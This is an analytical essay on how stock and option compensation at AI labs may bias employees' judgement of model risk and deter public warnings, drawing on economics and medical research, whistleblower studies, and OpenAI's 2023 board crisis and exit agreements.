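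Founders were more or less immune to the effect, and executives with long tenures were less susceptible. Wowak suggests that founders care more about protecting their companies than about large payouts. Morgenson points out that such executives are also generally large shareholders. The arithmetic of options would predict this pattern, since a recently appointed executive with a new grant is in a similar position to the newcomer, and a founder with a large block of stock is more like the early hire. If that explanation is right, most of Anthropic's long-serving staff should behave more like the founders in the study than like the executives who had more recalls.

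That is only mildly reassuring. Contaminated food or a faulty device rarely does more damage than its manufacturer is worth, so shareholders would bear much of the cost. The study can't show how the same people would treat a small chance of a much larger disaster. It also concerns chief executives, who, unlike individual researchers, can set a company's priorities.

### Seeing what one hopes to see

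Psychologists and economists have found that people with a stake in a question tend to reach convenient answers without noticing. Owning shares could therefore affect how researchers at AI labs judge risk, even though most would deny that they trade safety for money and most of those are probably telling the truth.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a series of experiments by the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein. Pairs of students received the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000, and the experimenters randomly made one student the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before negotiating, each student guessed how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages, and earned a reward for a close guess. The judge had awarded $30,560. Across the series, the plaintiffs' average guess was almost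 twice the defendants'. The further apart a pair's guesses were, the less likely they were to settle, even though every delay cost both of them money.

In a 1995 version of the experiment, some students learned their side before they read the case materials and others only afterwards. Of the pairs who knew first, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out later. The design rests on the idea that it is easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate already made (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise trace the bias to selective evaluation of information. An employee at an AI lab owns her shares before she reads the test results, so she resembles the students who knew their side first.

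Making students write down the weaknesses in their own case reduced the bias. In an experiment with 49 pairs of business students, it cut the average gap between the two sides' guesses from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the proportion of pairs that failed to settle from 35% to 4%. Telling students about the bias did not help, and they expected their opponents to show it but thought they were immune.

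The effect may be smaller than these numbers suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment and found that knowing one's side first again made settlement less likely, but by much less. Hippel and Hoeppner consider the replication successful, though their own statistical analysis gave most weight to there being no effect.

Plaintiffs in these experiments and employees with shares both have money at stake and a side to argue for. To judge how equity affects employees' views of risk, one has to separate the effect of the money from the effect of having a side to argue for.

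### Auditors, agents and fixed fees

Auditors are supposed to be impartial, but the companies they audit pay them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way such conflicts can compromise professionals without their noticing.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company, but not by a statistically significant amount. The approval gap appeared even though no money depended on the answers and the auditors had good reason to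 watch for bias. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form told them the study was about bias.

A second experiment comes closer to the comparison between equity and cash. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of an imaginary company, each with an agent who advised them on its value. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars by which the price moved in their client's favour, and a third set depended on the client to award them future business. Each agent also gave an estimate that only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value a panel of professors had settled on.

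The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The way the experimenters paid them made no significant difference. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing from a high or low price and could earn more by being accurate, but they still leaned towards their clients. They knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

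This suggests that an evaluator who works for a lab will favour it even if she has no shares. But the experiment is weak evidence that shares add no further bias. It had only 56 agents across six combinations of role and pay, or about nine in each, so it could have detected only a large effect. The payment of 50 cents per million dollars was also a weak incentive. Moore and colleagues speculate that money biases people less than loyalty does because money is such an obvious motive that people can attribute what they said to it. Equity could be worse than a bonus in this respect, since companies grant it partly to make employees feel like owners.

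Other experiments found that a financial stake alone can bias judgement. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) describes work by Guy Mayraz in which people became buyers or sellers at some future price and then had to predict that price. They had an incentive to be accurate and no client to please, but their predictions still shifted with how much they stood to gain from a high or low price. This is fairly similar to owning a share. Together, the experiments indicate that having a side and having a financial stake can each bias judgement. They don't show how much a large stake adds to the bias of someone who already has a side.

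### When colleagues own shares too

At an AI lab, nearly everyone who might correct a biased colleague has the same stake. Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, built a model of how denial could spread in such a group. Everyone sees the same news about a shared project and decides whether to face it. Those who face bad news stop working on the project, and those who deny it carry on. Each person's eventual payoff is

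θ × [αe + (1 − α)E]

where θ is the value of the project, which can be negative, e is 1 if she carries on and 0 if she stops, and E is the proportion of her colleagues who carry on. The fraction α measures how far her payoff depends on her own choice. The rest depends on everyone else's. People also enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and dread bad ones, which is what tempts them to deny bad news.

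In an invented example, θ is 10 if the project is sound and −10 if it is dangerous, good news arrives 80% of the time, and carrying on requires 1 unit of effort from each person. Four fifths of each person's payoff depends on colleagues, so α is 0.2. The pleasure or dread of anticipating a payoff counts a quarter as much as the payoff itself. In this case, the news is bad.

| Colleagues | Employee | Effort | Payoff from project | Anticipation | Total |
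|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face it | Faces it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face it | Denies it | −1 | −2 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Deny it | Faces it | 0 | −8 | −2 | −10 |
| Deny it | Denies it | −1 | −10 | +1.5 | −9.5 |

If an employee's colleagues face bad news, she does better to face it too, because they will stop what they are doing and little harm will follow. If they are in denial, facing the news means realising that they are about to ruin her and that she can't stop them. She is slightly better off joining them, though her optimism comforts her less because she half knows that people there ignore warnings. The same group could therefore settle into realism or denial, and denial leaves each of them much worse off.

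Bénabou finds that denial becomes more likely as people's fortunes depend more on the group. If only 30% of the employee's payoff depended on her colleagues, she would face the news whatever they did. He expects denial to be worst with new and complex technologies that are usually profitable but have a small chance of disaster, and among people whose investments are hard to sell. Private AI labs fit this description fairly well. Where managers' decisions affect staff more than staff's decisions affect managers, staff also tend to adopt their managers' beliefs.

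The model shows how shares could spread denial, but not how often they do. Salaries, reputations and specialised skills also tie people to an employer, so some of the effect would remain if everyone were paid in cash. When carrying on would still benefit the group despite the bad news, the model predicts the opposite effect, in which colleagues' optimism makes the news easier to face.

Bénabou cites two suggestive cases. Enron's employees held an average of 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have sold at nearly any point before the company collapsed in 2001, but most never did. Employees of the investment bank Bear Stearns held 30% of its stock until the last day. People who knew their company was doomed would presumably have sold, although loyalty and inertia can also keep people from selling.

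### Bankers who bought houses

Employees' housing decisions are better evidence of what they believed than their company shares, because loyalty to an employer is not a reason to buy a second home. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used housing decisions to test whether bankers had known that American house prices were about to crash. They used the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference to pick 400 mid-level managers whose firms packaged mortgages into securities or invested in them. They traced the managers' homes through public records and compared them with the homes of 400 financial analysts who covered other industries and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property.

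If the mortgage managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold homes in 2004 to 2006 or at least avoided buying more. Instead they increased their exposure to housing, mainly by buying second homes and moving to more expensive ones. They did this more in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the analysts and lawyers, and they sold many of their recent purchases between 2007 and 2009.

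So these managers seem to have believed in the boom, and were probably not selling mortgages that they privately expected to fail in a general crash. Large bonuses might explain some of their home purchases, so Cheng and colleagues compared them with analysts at similar firms, who had also done well. They also found little sign that the mortgage managers bought more cautiously relative to their incomes. But they couldn't see the managers' other investments, so some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere.

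The study doesn't establish where the optimism came from. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that pay might have distorted the managers' beliefs, but optimists about housing may also have been more likely to choose the mortgage business. The pay in question was largely bonuses, so the finding isn't about equity. It does make it less convincing to defend AI labs by pointing to their researchers' sincerity. A researcher who keeps her savings in company stock and tells her family not to worry is probably sincere, but the mortgage managers were probably sincere in their optimism too.

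### Favourable findings in medical research

Medicine has the most evidence on whether money affects professional judgements of risk and benefit. Nearly all of it concerns who paid for a study. In 2003 Justin Bekelman, Yan Li and Cary Gross combined eight reviews covering 1,140 studies. The odds that a study reached a conclusion favourable to industry were 3.6 times as high if industry had sponsored it. If half of independent studies were favourable, 78% of sponsored ones would be.

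A later review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, found a smaller difference. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reported in 2017 that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than other studies to have favourable results on whether the treatment worked, and 34% more likely to have favourable conclusions. On the same assumption, 67% of sponsored studies would have favourable conclusions. The estimate for side effects, which are closer to safety, was too imprecise to show whether there was a difference.

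The Cochrane review gives some idea of how the bias works. Sponsored studies were no worse on most standard measures of quality, and they were better at keeping doctors and patients from knowing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less well. A company can also choose a weak rival drug for comparison, or measure the outcomes on which its own product does best, and still run a sound trial. Some of the difference may not be bias, since companies prefer to pay for trials they expect to succeed.

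In a 2017 study that came closer to measuring the effect of personal gain, Rosa Ahn and colleagues checked whether the lead investigators of 195 drug trials published in 2013 had financial ties to the drug's manufacturer. Results were positive in 103 of the 132 trials where at least one investigator had ties (78%), compared with 33 of the other 63 (52%). After adjusting for who funded the trial, the odds of a positive result were still about 3.6 times as high when an investigator had ties.

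Most of those ties were not equity. Of the 397 lead investigators, 156 had received consulting or advisory payments and only 41 reported owning stock. The main estimate combines all the ties, but these counts limit how much stock ownership could explain. If the 132 trials with ties had succeeded at the same rate as the others, about 69 would have been positive, so there were 34 extra successes. Even if the 41 stockholders had each led a different trial and all those trials had been positive, stock ownership would account for only about 20 of the extra successes. The other 14 or more must have some other cause, such as consulting fees, or companies seeking out investigators who work on promising drugs.

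Stock might still bias an investigator more than a consulting fee does, because its value depends directly on the result. Critics of equity often cite the medical evidence, but it is mostly about sponsorship and fees, which are paid in cash.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

The best-known case involving equity is the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder that prevents the body from clearing ammonia, which he controlled with drugs and diet. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, where doctors injected him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene. He died four days later after a severe immune reaction.

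James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, founded the company Genovo in 1992. Genovo paid for roughly a fifth of the institute's budget in return for rights to its discoveries. Wilson reportedly held up to 30% of the company, and the university had a smaller stake. When another biotech firm bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's shares were reportedly worth $13.5 million and the university's $1.4 million. The consent form had mentioned these financial interests.

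FDA inspectors found that Gelsinger's ammonia level before the injection was above the trial's limit, and that earlier patients had suffered liver reactions that should have led the researchers to stop and consult the agency. The consent form also left out the deaths of monkeys that had received a high dose of a similar virus. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington together paid just over $1 million to settle government allegations that the researchers had made false statements about the trial. Wilson accepted limits on leading research with human subjects until 2010, and neither he nor the institutions admitted wrongdoing.

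The investigators did not establish that Wilson's shares caused any of these failures. He was not the only person making decisions, and success would have brought the team scientific fame as well as money. The team chose fairly healthy adults because an ethicist had advised that parents of dying babies couldn't give free consent. Researchers who had come to believe that their treatment was safe might be expected to make each of these mistakes, and both owning shares and years of work on the treatment could have encouraged that belief. The conflict would have been much the same if the university had paid Wilson the same amount as a cash bonus for a successful trial.

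### Testing an AI model

Evaluators at AI labs can easily make this kind of sincere error. Suppose a team tests whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and it fails in 20 attempts. The model may be incapable of it, or the team may have given it poor instructions or too few tools. Someone who hopes for a reassuring answer may stop there, while someone who suspects a danger keeps improving the test. Neither has falsified anything, but they will write different reports. Like a drug company choosing what to compare its product with, an evaluator can influence the result before collecting any data.

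The amounts at stake are also far larger than in the experiments. An evaluator with $10 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a delayed launch cut the price by 2%. Nobody has measured how a stake that large affects someone's reading of an ambiguous result, but it would be surprising if it had no effect. However, the fixed-fee agents were biased without any stake, so paying evaluators in cash might remove less of the problem than expected.

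Shareholders may not always want reassuring results. A finding that a model is alarmingly good at hacking also shows that it is very capable, which may impress customers and investors. Evidence that a model deceives its users, or that its safeguards don't work, doesn't have this appeal. If equity biases evaluators, the bias should therefore appear mainly in tests of a model's behaviour and safeguards, and might be absent or reversed in tests of its abilities. Evaluators can also build a reputation by discovering dangers, which gives them a reason to report those dangers even when doing so could lower the share price.

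How quickly errors are discovered varies in the same way. If a lab overrates its safeguards, outsiders may find ways around them soon after release. If it underrates the chance that a model will behave badly in some rare situation, years might pass before anyone finds out, whereas the students could learn what the judge had awarded.

A lab could study the bias by giving the same ambiguous test records to employees with large holdings, employees with few shares and outside experts on fixed fees, and comparing their ratings. It would not tell them which model the records came from. The gap between the outside experts and the employees with few shares would mostly reflect working for the lab, and any further gap among employees might reflect the shares. Long-serving staff own the most shares and also know the models best, so a better study would test the same people again after they had sold.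 Under Anthropic's lock-up, many of its staff will have the chance to sell over the coming year.

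## What a public warning costs an employee who holds shares

An AI lab employee who judges the evidence soberly and concludes that a model is dangerous still has to decide whom to tell. If she tells her manager, the share price doesn't move and she will probably keep her job. If she tells a journalist or a regulator, her shares may fall, the company may fire her before the rest of her equity vests, and her next job may pay less.

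### Adding up the cost

In money, the expected cost of a public warning is roughly

V × d + p × (U + L)

where V is the value of her vested equity, d is the proportion by which she expects the warning to lower the share price, p is the chance that she loses her job, U is the value of her unvested equity, and L is the income she would lose over the rest of her career. (The formula treats options as shares and ignores the fall in her unvested equity if she keeps her job.)

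Suppose she has $10 million vested and $4 million unvested. She expects a 2% fall in the share price and a 50% chance of dismissal. Her salary is $500,000, and if the company fires her she will spend a year without work and then earn 8% less for ten years, which comes to $900,000. All these numbers are invented. The expected cost is:

- fall in vested equity: $10 million × 2% = $200,000
- forfeited equity: 50% × $4 million = $2 million
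- lost income: 50% × $900,000 = $450,000
- total: $2.65 million

Forfeiture costs her ten times as much as the fall in the share price, even though she has much more vested equity than unvested.

The reverse holds whenever V × d is greater than p × U. With her holdings and a 50% chance of dismissal, the share price would have to fall by more than 20%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found an average fall of about that size in the two days around the exposure of a large corporate fraud. (They studied companies that shareholders had sued, and shareholders tend to sue after the price has dropped, so this is probably far more than a typical warning would do.)

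The share price also matters more if dismissal is unlikely. If an anonymous tip cut the chance of dismissal below 5%, she would expect to lose less from forfeiture than from the 2% price fall. A long-serving colleague with $30 million vested and $1 million unvested would expect to lose slightly more from the price fall than from forfeiture, even with a 50% chance of dismissal. Someone who has already resigned has no unvested equity left to lose, so her main financial worry is the share price, as long as the company can't interfere with the shares she kept.

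Other people may also know about the danger. If there is a 90% chance that one of them will reveal it soon anyway, her warning adds only $20,000 to her expected loss on the shares, a tenth of the full loss. But she would still face the same risk of dismissal, so each person who knows has a reason to wait for someone else to speak.

### What happens to whistleblowers

No one has good figures on how often AI labs fire people who speak out, but there is evidence from other industries. Employees exposed 27 of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, in 17 cases under their own names. In 82% of those 17 cases, the whistleblower reported that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

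*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) used a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits that accused companies of defrauding the American government. More than a third of the employees said the company had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. Both studies rely on whistleblowers' own accounts of retaliation, and neither covers people whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

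Dey and colleagues are more reassuring about careers. They found professional profiles for 89 of the whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job. In 52% of cases the new job was at least as good as the old one. They estimated that a larger group had incomes 7.3% to 8.6% lower than similar colleagues over the following ten years. They inferred income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so the estimate is rough and would miss most of the loss for someone who forfeited millions of dollars in shares.

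### The same employee paid in cash

Suppose two colleagues have the same salary, chance of dismissal and career prospects as the shareholder. The lab promised the first colleague deferred cash equal to the value of the shareholder's unvested equity on the day it was granted. If the share price has since risen tenfold and the equity is now worth $4 million, that colleague's deferred cash is $400,000. The second colleague gets all her pay in cash straight away.

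| Pay | Price fall | Forfeited pay | Lost income | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | $450,000 | $2,650,000 |
| Deferred cash | none | $200,000 | $450,000 | $650,000 |
| Immediate cash | none | none | $450,000 | $450,000 |

The warning costs the shareholder $2 million more than it costs the colleague with deferred cash. Most of the difference, $1.8 million, comes from the growth of a grant she doesn't yet own. The other $200,000 comes from the warning's effect on the share price.

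A new employer rarely replaces the growth in her shares. It bases its offer on what she can do for it now, which might well cover the $400,000 her old lab first promised, but it has little reason to pay her for the rise in a rival's shares. She therefore permanently loses most of what she forfeits, while the colleague who forfeits deferred cash may recover most of it.

The shareholder has more to forfeit than her colleague only if the share price has risen since the grant. If it had halved, her unvested equity would be worth $200,000, and she would have less to forfeit than her colleague. The formula also measures the loss in dollars, not hardship. Someone with $10 million may find it easier to live without a salary than a colleague with ordinary savings would.

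Employees respond to the threat of forfeiture, at least when they decide whether to quit. Gong, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *Retention Effects of Employee Stock Options*, found that option owners' quit rate rose by 88% to 239% shortly after a vesting date. Options delayed their departures by three to five months. *The Option to Quit* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a similar pattern at American firms, where staff turnover fell while widely granted options were vesting and then rose by about as much.

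Chief executives are also more likely to leave when they would forfeit less equity. A change in accounting rules led 723 firms to abolish the vesting periods on existing options, which let their chief executives keep 33% more options if they left. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2018) found that the rate at which these executives left voluntarily then rose from 5% to 21%.

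These studies don't measure whether people speak out, but someone who puts off resigning until her options vest might put off a warning for the same reason. A delay of a few months may not matter much in an accounting case, but a lab could easily decide whether to release a model in that time.

### Ordinary work and news that moves the price

Economists have long doubted that options make ordinary employees of large companies work harder. Chang (2001), describing research by the Stanford economist Paul Oyer, gives the example of a recent business graduate who creates $1 million of value for a multibillion-dollar company and gains less than a dollar through her options. The employee with $14 million of equity would gain about $9 by creating the same value if her company were worth $1.5 trillion. But a warning that lowered the share price by 2% would take $30 billion off the company's value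 and cost her $280,000, including the loss on her unvested equity.

Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, tested the usual justification for options, that they motivate employees, by working out what middle managers' jobs would have to be like to justify their grants. They rejected this explanation and concluded that companies more plausibly use options to attract optimistic employees and retain staff. They allowed a narrow exception for cases in which an employee can do something that has an enormous effect on the company's value, requires very little sacrifice from her and is extremely hard for the company to observe.

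Silence about a serious danger seems to fit Oyer and Schaefer's exception, though they were not writing about whistleblowing. Silence could be worth billions to the company, it takes no effort, and managers may never learn who knew. So equity could have almost no effect on how hard a researcher works and still have a large effect on whether she calls a journalist.

Her colleagues have money at stake as well. A 2% fall from the offer price would cost Anthropic's current and former staff nearly $5 billion in total. Even an employee who doesn't care about her own shares might hesitate to cost her friends money, which she would not have to consider if the company paid its staff in cash.

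### Option grants at companies that misreported

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) provides the most direct evidence on whether equity keeps employees silent. Companies usually misreport their finances to look more successful, which raises the share price. Employees with options therefore gain as long as nobody finds out, so managers with something to hide might grant more options.

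According to Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal teaches, the researchers used 784 cases of alleged misreporting at 663 companies, drawn from class actions that shareholders filed between 1996 and 2011. They compared these companies with every other company in a standard database of executive pay. The lawyer Cydney Posner reports the main results, which concern options for staff below the top executives.

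| Companies | Options granted, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Misreporting companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Misreporting companies, after exposure | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Misreporting companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

(The 2.49% can't be an average of the last two rows, since it is higher than both, so the comparisons must use slightly different samples.)

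Option grants were 78% larger at companies where no employee blew the whistle than at companies where one did. Employees at the companies without a whistleblower also held options on a total of 6.14% of the company's stock, compared with 3.47% at the others. One of the researchers told the Wall Street Journal that "companies compensate you for not speaking up."

The first part of the table gives that claim only modest support. During the misreporting, the gap in option grants between companies that misreported and the comparison group was 0.87 percentage points, but 0.55 points of it existed before the misreporting began. At most about a third of the gap therefore looks like a response to having something to hide. The drop after exposure is bigger, but a company whose share price has just collapsed has many reasons to change how it pays people.

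The difference between companies with and without a whistleblower is more striking, but company size could explain some of it. In a random sample of listed companies, Oyer and Schaefer found that those with broad option plans averaged 970 employees, compared with about 10,000 at those without. A small company has fewer people who might blow the whistle and gets less attention from journalists.

The amounts also seem too small to keep people quiet. At a hypothetical company worth $5 billion with 10,000 employees, a 20% fall in the share price would cost the average employee about $6,100 if staff options cover 6.14% of the stock, and about $3,500 if they cover 3.47%. The extra $2,600 seems very unlikely to silence someone who was otherwise willing to lose her job.

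The average may be misleading, though, because the people who know about a fraud tend to be well paid. In government survey data that Oyer and Schaefer used, non-executive employees who earned over $75,000 were less than 6% of the workforce at establishments that granted options but received 61% of the options by value. Their extra loss could be tens of thousands of dollars.

### Sloan's objection

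In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a reply published alongside the study, Sloan (2016) calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and argues that further research must rule out other explanations. Call and colleagues themselves conceded that they couldn't observe why employees stayed silent.

Sloan offered two other explanations. A company short of cash may pay its staff in options because it can't afford salaries, and may also make its accounts look better than they are because it is in trouble. Or managers may first inflate the share price and then pay staff in options because overvalued stock is a cheap form of pay. In either case, misreporting and large option grants would occur together even if no one was trying to buy silence.

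In *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) tested both explanations in a broader setting, using 9,508 company-years from 2004 to 2016. They studied earnings management, which means arranging a company's accounts or transactions to give a misleading picture of its performance. Companies did more of it when ordinary staff had more stock options, and neither a shortage of cash nor overvalued stock explained the result.

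The increase came through business decisions, such as giving customers overly generous credit or overproducing goods so that each unit appeared cheaper to make, rather than through accounting judgements, which executives control more closely. This suggests that ordinary employees were involved, but Holderness and colleagues couldn't separate what staff did on their own initiative from what executives told them to do.

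They also found a stronger link in companies with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price and colleagues can monitor one another, as one would expect if equity changes behaviour. The link was weaker where boards were more independent. All of this evidence concerns how companies present their earnings. It makes Sloan's two explanations less likely in that setting, but leaves open whether options stop people from reporting a fraud.

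Experiments can avoid the problem of companies choosing whom to pay in options, though they have other problems. For the working paper *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, Scheetz, Wall and Wilson recruited 211 people who had received options. The participants read about a manager who gets about 80% of her pay in options and discovers an accounting fraud, then rated from one to seven how likely they would be to report it. Their ratings averaged 5.69. Ratings from a separate group of 216 salaried employees, who read no such details about options, averaged 5.85, and the difference was not statistically significant.

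Scheetz and colleagues take this as support for Sloan. But 57% of the second group had held options at some point, so the contrast between the groups was weak. The participants were also considering an anonymous hotline, which carries little risk of dismissal and doesn't immediately affect the share price. The cost formula would also predict a small difference in that case.

Of the participants who read that some options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and most realised that this would be insider trading. A whistleblower who sold first would avoid the fall in the share price, but staff at a private lab or under a lock-up usually can't sell, even if they are willing to break the law.

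*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared managers who held restricted stock with managers who held stock they could freely sell. Restricted stock made managers more willing to blow the whistle when the law offered a large reward, but could make them less willing when it didn't. The effect of equity therefore seems to depend on its terms and on what else the employee stands to gain, so any single estimate is hard to apply to AI labs.

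A 20% fall from Anthropic's offer price would cost current employees a crude average of about $9 million each, more than a thousand times the loss in the invented company. If options worth a few thousand dollars discourage whistleblowing at all, holdings this large could discourage it much more, but nobody has tested this.

### Who exposes fraud

Owning shares could also make employees quicker to expose wrongdoing, since a fraud that grows for years may destroy the company. The evidence for this is weak. Dyck and colleagues examined 216 alleged frauds, 152 of which were exposed by someone other than the company's management. Employees exposed 17% of those 152, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators each exposed 13%, auditors about 10%, and shareholders only 3%.

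Shareholders rarely have inside information, so their poor record as watchdogs isn't surprising. Employees with options have both inside information and a financial stake. Dyck and colleagues therefore tried counting employees at companies with large employee option holdings as investors, but this didn't make people with a financial stake look like better watchdogs. But "large" meant an average of more than $6,699 per employee, so this is a test of modest stakes.

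Money can also discourage warnings when no equity is involved. Auditors aren't supposed to own shares in their clients, but they stand to lose years of fees. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with around 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds came to light in some other way. Money can encourage warnings too. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the law often lets whistleblowers claim part of what the government recovers, compared with 14% elsewhere.

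All these studies miss the frauds that nobody discovered. If stock options kept everyone quiet at some companies, those companies would not be in the data, and the studies would understate the effect.

### Dangers that break no rule

Accounting fraud is comparatively easy to report, because detailed rules govern what a company may count as revenue and an employee can often point to documents that show a violation. Even so, the employee must meet a demanding standard to get legal protection. JD Supra describes a case under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report certain kinds of misconduct at listed companies. The employee had to believe that the misconduct had actually happened, and that belief had to be reasonable for someone with his training.

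An AI researcher may have nothing comparable to report. Suppose she thinks that a planned release carries a 2% chance of a catastrophe. The company may have broken no law and may have described the risk accurately in its own documents, and her managers may just think the chance is lower. If she warns the public and her estimate is right, there is still a 98% chance that no catastrophe happens and she looks as if she panicked. That reputation makes it harder for her to find another job and easier for the company to justify firing her.

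A vague warning may barely affect the share price. Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the existential risks listed in its registration statement, so an employee who repeated those warnings in an interview would give them no new information. The share price is more likely to fall if she reveals something specific, such as that the lab told regulators a model had passed a safety test it had failed. That case would also most resemble accounting fraud, because she could prove that the lab had made a false statement.

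Most warnings will be less clear-cut than that, and an employee who is unsure has a respectable reason to wait. She can run another test or ask another colleague without ever deciding to keep a secret. If she has $4 million vesting over the next year, each month of waiting is worth about $330,000 to her.

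## Warnings and silence among AI lab staff

The AI labs have produced far fewer cases to study than corporate fraud, where researchers can draw on hundreds of companies. In most of the AI cases, outsiders don't know how much equity the person held. But a few people have disclosed what they stood to lose, and for several years OpenAI tied departing employees' equity directly to their silence.

### The staff letter of November 2023

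OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors holding out resigned and reinstated him. Altman was back by Tuesday night, and most of the board left.

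Although the letter did not warn about safety, it matters here because OpenAI had presented the board's power to dismiss its chief executive as a safeguard. Altman had told an interviewer that year that this power was important. When the directors used it, employees with a financial interest in the outcome helped force them to back down.

Those employees were about to receive a lot of money, because investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale had been in its final stages. Fortune (2023) called it "as good as dead" without Altman, but the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Thrive was going ahead on the assumption that he would return.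 After he did, the sale resumed, and Heeter and Clark put its size at up to $1 billion, possibly more, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Current staff would have received an average of $1.3 million each if they had sold the full $1 billion, though other shareholders could sell too.

Staff also had reasons unrelated to their shares. PYMNTS reports that the signers complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations. They also wrote that they could not work for people who lacked "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". Someone on a plain salary could easily feel the same about directors who removed a popular chief executive without explaining why. And if OpenAI had hired many of the 747 recently, those recent hires had little vested equity to sell, although the future value of their unvested units still mattered to them.

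Peer pressure must account for some of the signatures. Wccftech, relaying Business Insider, reports that some employees felt pushed to sign. Once most of the company had signed, the few who hadn't would stand out as apparently not wanting Altman back, and few employees would want to be in that position when he returned. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, also signed and said he regretted his part. The pressure to sign makes the last few hundred signatures much weaker evidence of what people thought than the first few hundred.

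The threat to join Microsoft is odd because anyone who carried it out would have given up OpenAI equity and the share sale. One former employee told Business Insider that it was a bluff. If OpenAI had paid everyone in cash, Microsoft's offer to hire every signer would have protected most of their income, making the threat more believable. But staff would also have had less financial reason to care whether OpenAI survived. Equity gave them a reason to want OpenAI restored quickly under a chief executive whom investors trusted. Money probably brought the letter closer to unanimous support, but a majority might well have signed without it.

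### OpenAI's exit papers

Over the following six months, OpenAI lost much of its safety staff. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* lists seven safety researchers who left in that time, including Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Both resigned in the same week of May 2024. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI, while Leike at first wrote only "I resigned."

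Most of the others were silent. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), published on the news site Vox on 17 May, gave a reason. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

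Documents that Vox published five days later show how the arrangement worked:

- A leaver received a letter stating that she had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested units. The agreement that came with it contained the ban on criticism.
- In practice she could have much less time. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and when one employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
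- One man refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would have kept his units with no practical way to sell them.
- The holding company's incorporation documents let OpenAI reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion", and choose who could sell.

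Companies often offer departing staff extra money for signing such a release, but OpenAI offered to let them keep equity they had already earned. In the cost formula for a public warning, this put vested equity at risk of forfeiture as well as unvested equity. A departing employee with $10 million in vested equity could have lost all of it, rather than the $200,000 she would otherwise have lost if her criticism cut the share price by 2%.

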